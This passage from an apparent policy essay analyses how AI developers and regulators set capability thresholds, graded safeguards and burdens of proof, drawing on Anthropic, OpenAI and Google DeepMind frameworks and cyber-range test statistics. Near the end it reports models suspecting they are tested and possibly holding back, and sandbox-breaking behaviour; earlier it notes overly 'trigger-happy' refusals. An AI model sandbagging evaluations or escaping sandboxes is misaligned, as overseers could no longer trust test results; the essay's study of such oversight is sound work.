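A developer who can only release a model or withhold it loses a lot from a false alarm. The developer loses less if narrower safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, so those safeguards make sense at a lower probability of danger.

Suppose a missed danger costs 100 units and withholding a safe model costs 50. With no other option, the developer should withhold the model when it is more than 33% likely to be dangerous. Now add a safeguard like Fable 5's, which passes biology questions to a weaker model. It costs five units if the model is safe, and it prevents 80% of the harm if the model is dangerous. The cheapest choice is then:

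| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | No extra safeguard |
| 6% to 69% | Pass biology questions to a weaker model |
| Above 69% | Withhold the model |

The graded safeguard lets the developer act much earlier and removes most of the reason for withholding the model. A model that the clean test flags, at 26%, would get the biology filter and still be available to everyone else.

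Making the safeguard more precise lowers the trigger further. Anthropic says its August update cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. If the burden on users fell by the same share, from five units to 0.75, the trigger would drop from 6% to about 1%. This holds only if the new filter catches as many dangerous requests as the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but a few more missed requests could outweigh the benefit if each does enough harm.

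Filters can also distinguish between requests within a field. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would help an attack against how much it would help defenders, and considering how often legitimate users ask for it. It argues that bans on whole topics restrict defenders too much. Anthropic similarly lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in source code, but it widened the safety margin for other cybersecurity requests because the model was more capable.

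Developers can also vary the safeguards by user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that capability thresholds specify what developers should do but give little guidance on who may use the capability, and proposes tiers of access. For example, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, has fewer safeguards and is available to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. Checking users in advance also avoids the problem that Campbell and colleagues found, because the model no longer has to judge whether a stranger's claim of authorisation is true.

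Identity checks don't reveal intent. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic closed the accounts of researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate science. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the researchers meant harm. Developers may never learn whether they made the right decision in cases like this, so a safeguard's error rates in real use will remain partly uncertain.

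Developers also reverse a safeguard only if they have a reason to. Users complained loudly about Fable 5, and even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic relaxed them within about two months. A restriction that affects a small or quiet group could last much longer. A review date helps because the developer then has to justify keeping the safeguard.

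### Who bears each cost

A false alarm harms the developer, which loses sales, and users such as biologists and network defenders. Verified access protects some of those users, but it probably works better for a researcher at a large university than for someone working independently. Much of the harm from a missed danger falls on people who never used the model and had no say in its release.

These differences affect where each party would set the cutoff. Suppose a missed danger does society 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, so that the right cutoff is about a 1% probability of danger. A developer that bears all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger would wait until the probability reached 9%. A regulator who takes the full blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the blame for a delayed medicine would act at 0.1%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)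 similarly notes that, when setting thresholds for which companies face audits, people differ in how many unnecessary audits they would accept to avoid missing a dangerous company.

A developer and a regulator can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about safeguards. Publishing the relative weight given to missed dangers and false alarms separately from the estimated probability would show which of the two they disagree about. It would also make it harder for a developer to defend a release by adjusting the messiness discount when the real reason is that it gives less weight to a missed danger.

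## Writing the threshold rule

A threshold rule has to turn an uncertain test result into a decision that outsiders can check. It therefore has to specify, before the test, how to adjust for real work being messier than the test.

### Four places for an adjustment

Take the model with a 16-hour horizon and a pathway step that takes a skilled person four hours. A regulator who believes that tests overstate real ability threefold can write that belief into the rule in four places:

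| Where the adjustment goes | How the rule would read | Result for the 16-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Divide the measured horizon by three and compare it with four hours | 5.3 hours, so safeguards apply |
| The level of the threshold | Apply safeguards at a measured horizon of 12 hours | 16 hours, so safeguards apply |
| The kind of test | Apply safeguards if the model succeeds at least half the time on messy four-hour tasks | Unknown until someone runs the messy tests |
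| The burden of proof | Apply safeguards at a measured four hours unless the developer shows that real performance is lower | Safeguards apply until the developer shows it |

Dividing the score by three gives the same result as multiplying the threshold by three. But the regulator publishes the 12-hour threshold before anyone tests the model, while the developer usually calculates the score and can change the calculation afterwards. If the rule should include a discount at all, it is safer to apply it to the threshold. The rule should still state the original four hours, the factor of three and the version of the test suite. Otherwise readers may think that the dangerous work takes 12 hours, and may not notice when a new test suite makes the threshold obsolete.

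Requiring a messier test avoids having to guess how much to discount scores from a clean one, but someone has to build and run the messier test first. Making the adjustment through the burden of proof settles what happens until those results are available.

Some rules also include a safety margin, which lowers the trigger to allow for mistakes and fast progress. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model without stronger safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The original policy had a sixfold buffer for growth in scale. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict buffers confidently. A threefold margin and a threefold messiness discount cancel out, so a rule that includes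 both should state each separately.

### Who has to prove what

With a threefold discount, the 16-hour model's real horizon was somewhere between 2.5 and 11 hours. If the rule requires safeguards only once someone has shown the danger, this model needs none, because part of that range is below four hours. If the rule requires safeguards unless someone has ruled the danger out, the model needs them, because part of the range is above four hours.

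If the rule requires someone to show that a model is dangerous, any difficulty the test left out is a reason to doubt the result. A developer can point out that the test network had no defenders and discount the result by any amount, without measuring how much defenders would reduce the model's success. If the rule requires someone to rule out the danger, the omission counts against the developer, who has to measure that effect before relying on it.

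Whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold can depend on the burden of proof, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic estimated that AI progress was running at 1.88 times its earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires a doubling, which the estimate reached in 32 of 100 refits. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi objected that the data couldn't exclude a doubling. The data didn't establish a doubling either, so the two sides were applying different burdens of proof.

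A rule that waits for proof of danger works badly in biology, where nobody can ethically carry out the dangerous task. The alternative is to require developers to rule danger out, but this needs a stated level of acceptable risk and gets harder as models reach the top scores on the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

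The cost rule suggests that a developer should apply a safeguard with little downside, such as a filter on one subject, unless the evidence rules out the danger. Withholding a model should require stronger evidence that the danger is real.

### What the current frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends that developers across the industry bear the burden of proof. Once an AI system can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and states that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy sets no deciding test or score because Anthropic can't yet specify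 in detail which evaluations will settle the question. A developer can therefore argue for an adjustment of any size to account for the messiness of real work, and a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes real-world difficulty in the definitions of its two capability levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, which Anterola and colleagues quote, one way for a model to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Because these criteria already specify hardened targets, a success on a hardened network needs no further discount, but a success on an undefended one can't by itself establish that a model meets them. In biology, OpenAI compares what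 novices can do with the model to what they could do with the tools of 2021. The fixed date avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which a series of small increases in capability goes unnoticed. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so the wording may change.

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by outcome. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm already accounts for attacks that fail, so a complete estimate needs no separate discount for the messiness of real work. But tests don't measure expected harm directly, so evaluators have to estimate attempts, success rates and damage, and a low estimate of any of these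 has the same effect as an unstated discount.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bench-2-CoP* that, under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model typically counts as posing systemic risk because of the amount of computation used to train it. The code of practice for such models lists capabilities for developers to evaluate, including evading human oversight and automating AI research. Discounting a model's test scores because real work is messier does not change whether it meets a computing threshold, but messiness still matters when the developer chooses its tests.

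Prandi and colleagues had an AI model classify 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, and it found none on evading oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer therefore can't cover the code's list by reporting scores on familiar public benchmarks. The sample left out coding benchmarks and specialised tests like METR's, which may test for these abilities.

### Decisions from May 2025 to November 2026

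| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic provisionally treats it as past its first chemical and biological threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind judges it below its threshold for biological and similar weapons |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution |
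| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI cannot rule out that it is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI concludes that it is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic judges it past the first chemical and biological threshold but not the second |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic judges it short of the second chemical and biological threshold and of the AI research threshold |
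| 10 November 2026 | Future Anthropic models | Anthropic determines that it has met the AI research threshold |

OpenAI's early decisions followed the rule of acting unless the danger is ruled out. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model was High in biology, but applied the safeguards anyway. GPT-5.3-Codex is a clearer case. It failed all ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack, so a rule that required a completion would have left it without extra safeguards.

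A developer can add safeguards while it is still collecting evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had tightened its monitoring before reaching that conclusion, and Constantin estimates that this added about 20% in computing overhead.

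Anthropic acted as a precaution at its first chemical and biological threshold but has asked for more evidence at the second, which covers AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places the model below the second threshold "with some uncertainty". To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with it. Graders estimated the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

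thezvi agrees with that decision but asks what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a judgement that no possible result could overturn isn't really based on the test. The second threshold also guards against worse harm than the first. Under the cost rule, Anthropic should act there at a lower probability of danger, unless the extra safeguards are far more burdensome.

On 10 November, one day after the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic amended the documents for its planned share sale to state that it had met the AI research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

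The two documents are compatible because one assesses a single model and the other assesses the company's direction. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and it is plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Including expectations is sensible because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it has already happened. But Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. This would matter more if Anthropic were using its forecast to remove safeguards.

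OpenAI has also added checks that don't depend on a named threshold. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Graduated floors on a cyber range

These frameworks leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cybersecurity that outsiders could check. Its three levels, from lowest to highest, are completing a whole multi-step attack in a test, finding software vulnerabilities autonomously, and breaking into hardened targets from start to finish without help. A model reaches the lowest level if it completes AISI's range at a rate distinguishable from zero. The developer has to fix the agent software and the number of attempts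 in advance, and allow 100 million tokens per attempt.

The lowest rung has no discount for messiness, even though the test range has no defenders. The highest rung, which can require stronger safeguards, accounts for the difficulty of real targets. This handles messiness well because a result from a clean test still has consequences, without having to be treated as proof of success on a defended network.

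Anterola and colleagues state the rule in terms of a lower confidence bound, the lowest true completion rate reasonably compatible with the result. They calculate it with the Clopper–Pearson method. For the usual 95% range, the lower bound is the true rate that would produce a result this high or higher only 2.5% of the time, and the upper bound is the true rate that would produce a result this low or lower equally rarely.

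| Completions in 10 attempts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 65% |
| 6 | 26% | 88% |

AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview were three completions and, later, six. The true completion rate could plausibly be as low as 7% based on the first result and 26% based on the second. Both lower bounds are above zero, so either result puts the model on the lowest rung.

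Anterola and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky attempt, but this bound is above zero whenever there is at least one completion. One completion is therefore still enough to trigger safeguards. The bound would make a difference if the rung required it to reach a minimum above zero. A minimum of 5% would require at least three completions to trigger safeguards, and a minimum of 25% would require at least six.

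A rule of this kind also rewards a developer for testing less. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, but only a 23% chance in five. Using the upper bound instead rewards more testing. Ten straight failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, and a developer would need 72 to rule out a rate of 5%. A regulator could use the lower bound to decide when to require safeguards and the upper bound to decide when to let developers remove them.

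Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the computing budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with more, so the regulator should raise the budget as computing gets cheaper.

The proposed shared floor would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the range twice in ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy no longer contained a cyber threshold, so the company's response was voluntary. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of Mythos among the company's costly safety decisions.

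### A staged procedure for one model

Suppose a regulator wants to limit AI help with break-ins at well-defended networks. The 16-hour model goes through four stages:

| Stage | Rule | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean test | Apply interim safeguards if any of the undiscounted range is above four hours | 16 hours, with a range of 8 to 32, so safeguards apply |
| 2. Interim safeguards | Filter requests for help with break-ins, verify defenders who need full access, and monitor use inside the company | In place before release |
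| 3. Messier suite | Within 90 days, run 40 attempts against a defended network and compare the range with a published limit of 10% | 3 completions, or 7.5%, with a range of 1.6% to 20%, so safeguards stay |
| 4. Field trial | Run one only to lift the safeguards or settle a close case, with a published limit of a doubling in people's success rate | 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 21 of 100 without it, a ratio of 1.4 with a range of 0.9 to 2.3, so safeguards stay |

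The clean test is cheap and quick, so the developer can run it on every new model. Because the rule uses the top of the range, which in METR's estimates is often about twice the best estimate, safeguards would usually start when the best estimate is about two hours. If horizons double every four months, the developer would then have about four months before its best estimate for a later model reaches the threshold.

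Interim safeguards needn't keep the model from everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two levels of access used for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer can also improve the filter without waiting for a field trial. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but an outside tester should check this before a regulator accepts it.

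In the third stage, evaluators give the agent whatever help the expected attacker could provide. If the whole range were above 10%, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards. If it were below 10%, the developer could ask for a field trial, but couldn't remove the safeguards yet, because skilled people might get past the steps that stopped the agent. Here the range includes 10%, and running more attempts wouldn't help much. If the true rate were 7.5%, it would take about 550 attempts to have an even chance of ruling out 10%.

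The field trial compares how often skilled people succeed with and without the model on a network whose owner has agreed to the test. The uncertainty range for the ratio of the two success rates includes 2, so the model may double the success rate and the developer can't lift the safeguards. If 21 people had succeeded in each group, the range would have been about 0.6 to 1.7, and the developer could have lifted the safeguards for this model and for weaker ones.

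Autonomous action needs a separate rule. Suppose the same developer has a threshold for AI that completes eight-hour research projects without human help. A discount is reasonable here if the developer measured it on its own research with current models. If a published study puts the divisor at six, with a range of four to nine, the model's discounted horizon is 2.7 hours. Combining the uncertainty in the horizon with the uncertainty in the divisor gives a range of 1.2 to 6 hours. The whole range is below eight hours, so the model stays below this threshold even though it is past the one for misuse.

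The developer can rely on that discount only until progress could have closed the remaining distance:

time to expiry = doubling time × log₂(threshold / upper end of the discounted range)

The discount expires in about seven weeks if the upper end is six hours, the threshold is eight hours and the doubling time is four months. If the upper end were one hour, the discount would last a year. The expiry date matters even for a model that doesn't change, because better tools can make its agents more capable.

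The developer should publish the reason for the discount along with the number, and the reason should be specific enough to test. "Real research is messier" is too vague, but an outside evaluator can test "Our agents fail when nobody tells them which result matters" by checking whether the agents succeed more often when someone does tell them.

### How a rule is gamed or lapses

The simplest way for a developer to get around a threshold is to rewrite it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, if it took the wording of its second chemical and biological threshold at face value, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It argued that this reading didn't match the risk it was worried about, and in May it narrowed the definition to AI that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists that change and another to the AI research threshold. The narrower definition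 may well be better, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But a threshold does little to constrain a developer that can redefine it when its models approach it. A regulator could require the developer to judge current models by both the old and new wording and publish both results.

A developer can also choose which version of a model to test. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the released model to stay under the threshold, but offers no direct evidence. A threshold rule for AI research should cover the strongest version the developer uses internally, even if it releases a weaker one.

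Even a properly run test can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than Anthropic's other recent models. A model's failure on a test should therefore count towards lifting safeguards only after someone has checked the logs for signs that the model held back.

Rules also lapse when testing is delayed. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The three-day delay made little difference, but with horizons doubling every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six months. Anthropic also named cyber ability in its policy without setting a threshold or safeguards for it, then dropped the category in February 2026. A rule can prevent both kinds of lapse by keeping safeguards on whenever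 a test is overdue or a definition is missing.

The opposite failure is an interim safeguard that becomes permanent because nobody has a reason to pay for the next stage. The regulator can set a review date and publish how many legitimate requests the safeguard blocks. Developers who can't afford a field trial alone could share one.

Competition can also weaken a voluntary rule. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, objects that the 2026 version of the company's policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop alone if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic replies that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a reasonable argument for common rules, but until those rules exist, the public has to rely on each company's judgement. California's AI safety law doesn't solve this problem. As Anterola and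 colleagues point out, it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but sets no shared minimum standard. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply more easily.

Amodei has since proposed going further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard, without citing any incident. A regulator with those powers would still have to decide how much evidence of messiness is enough to allow a model to proceed.
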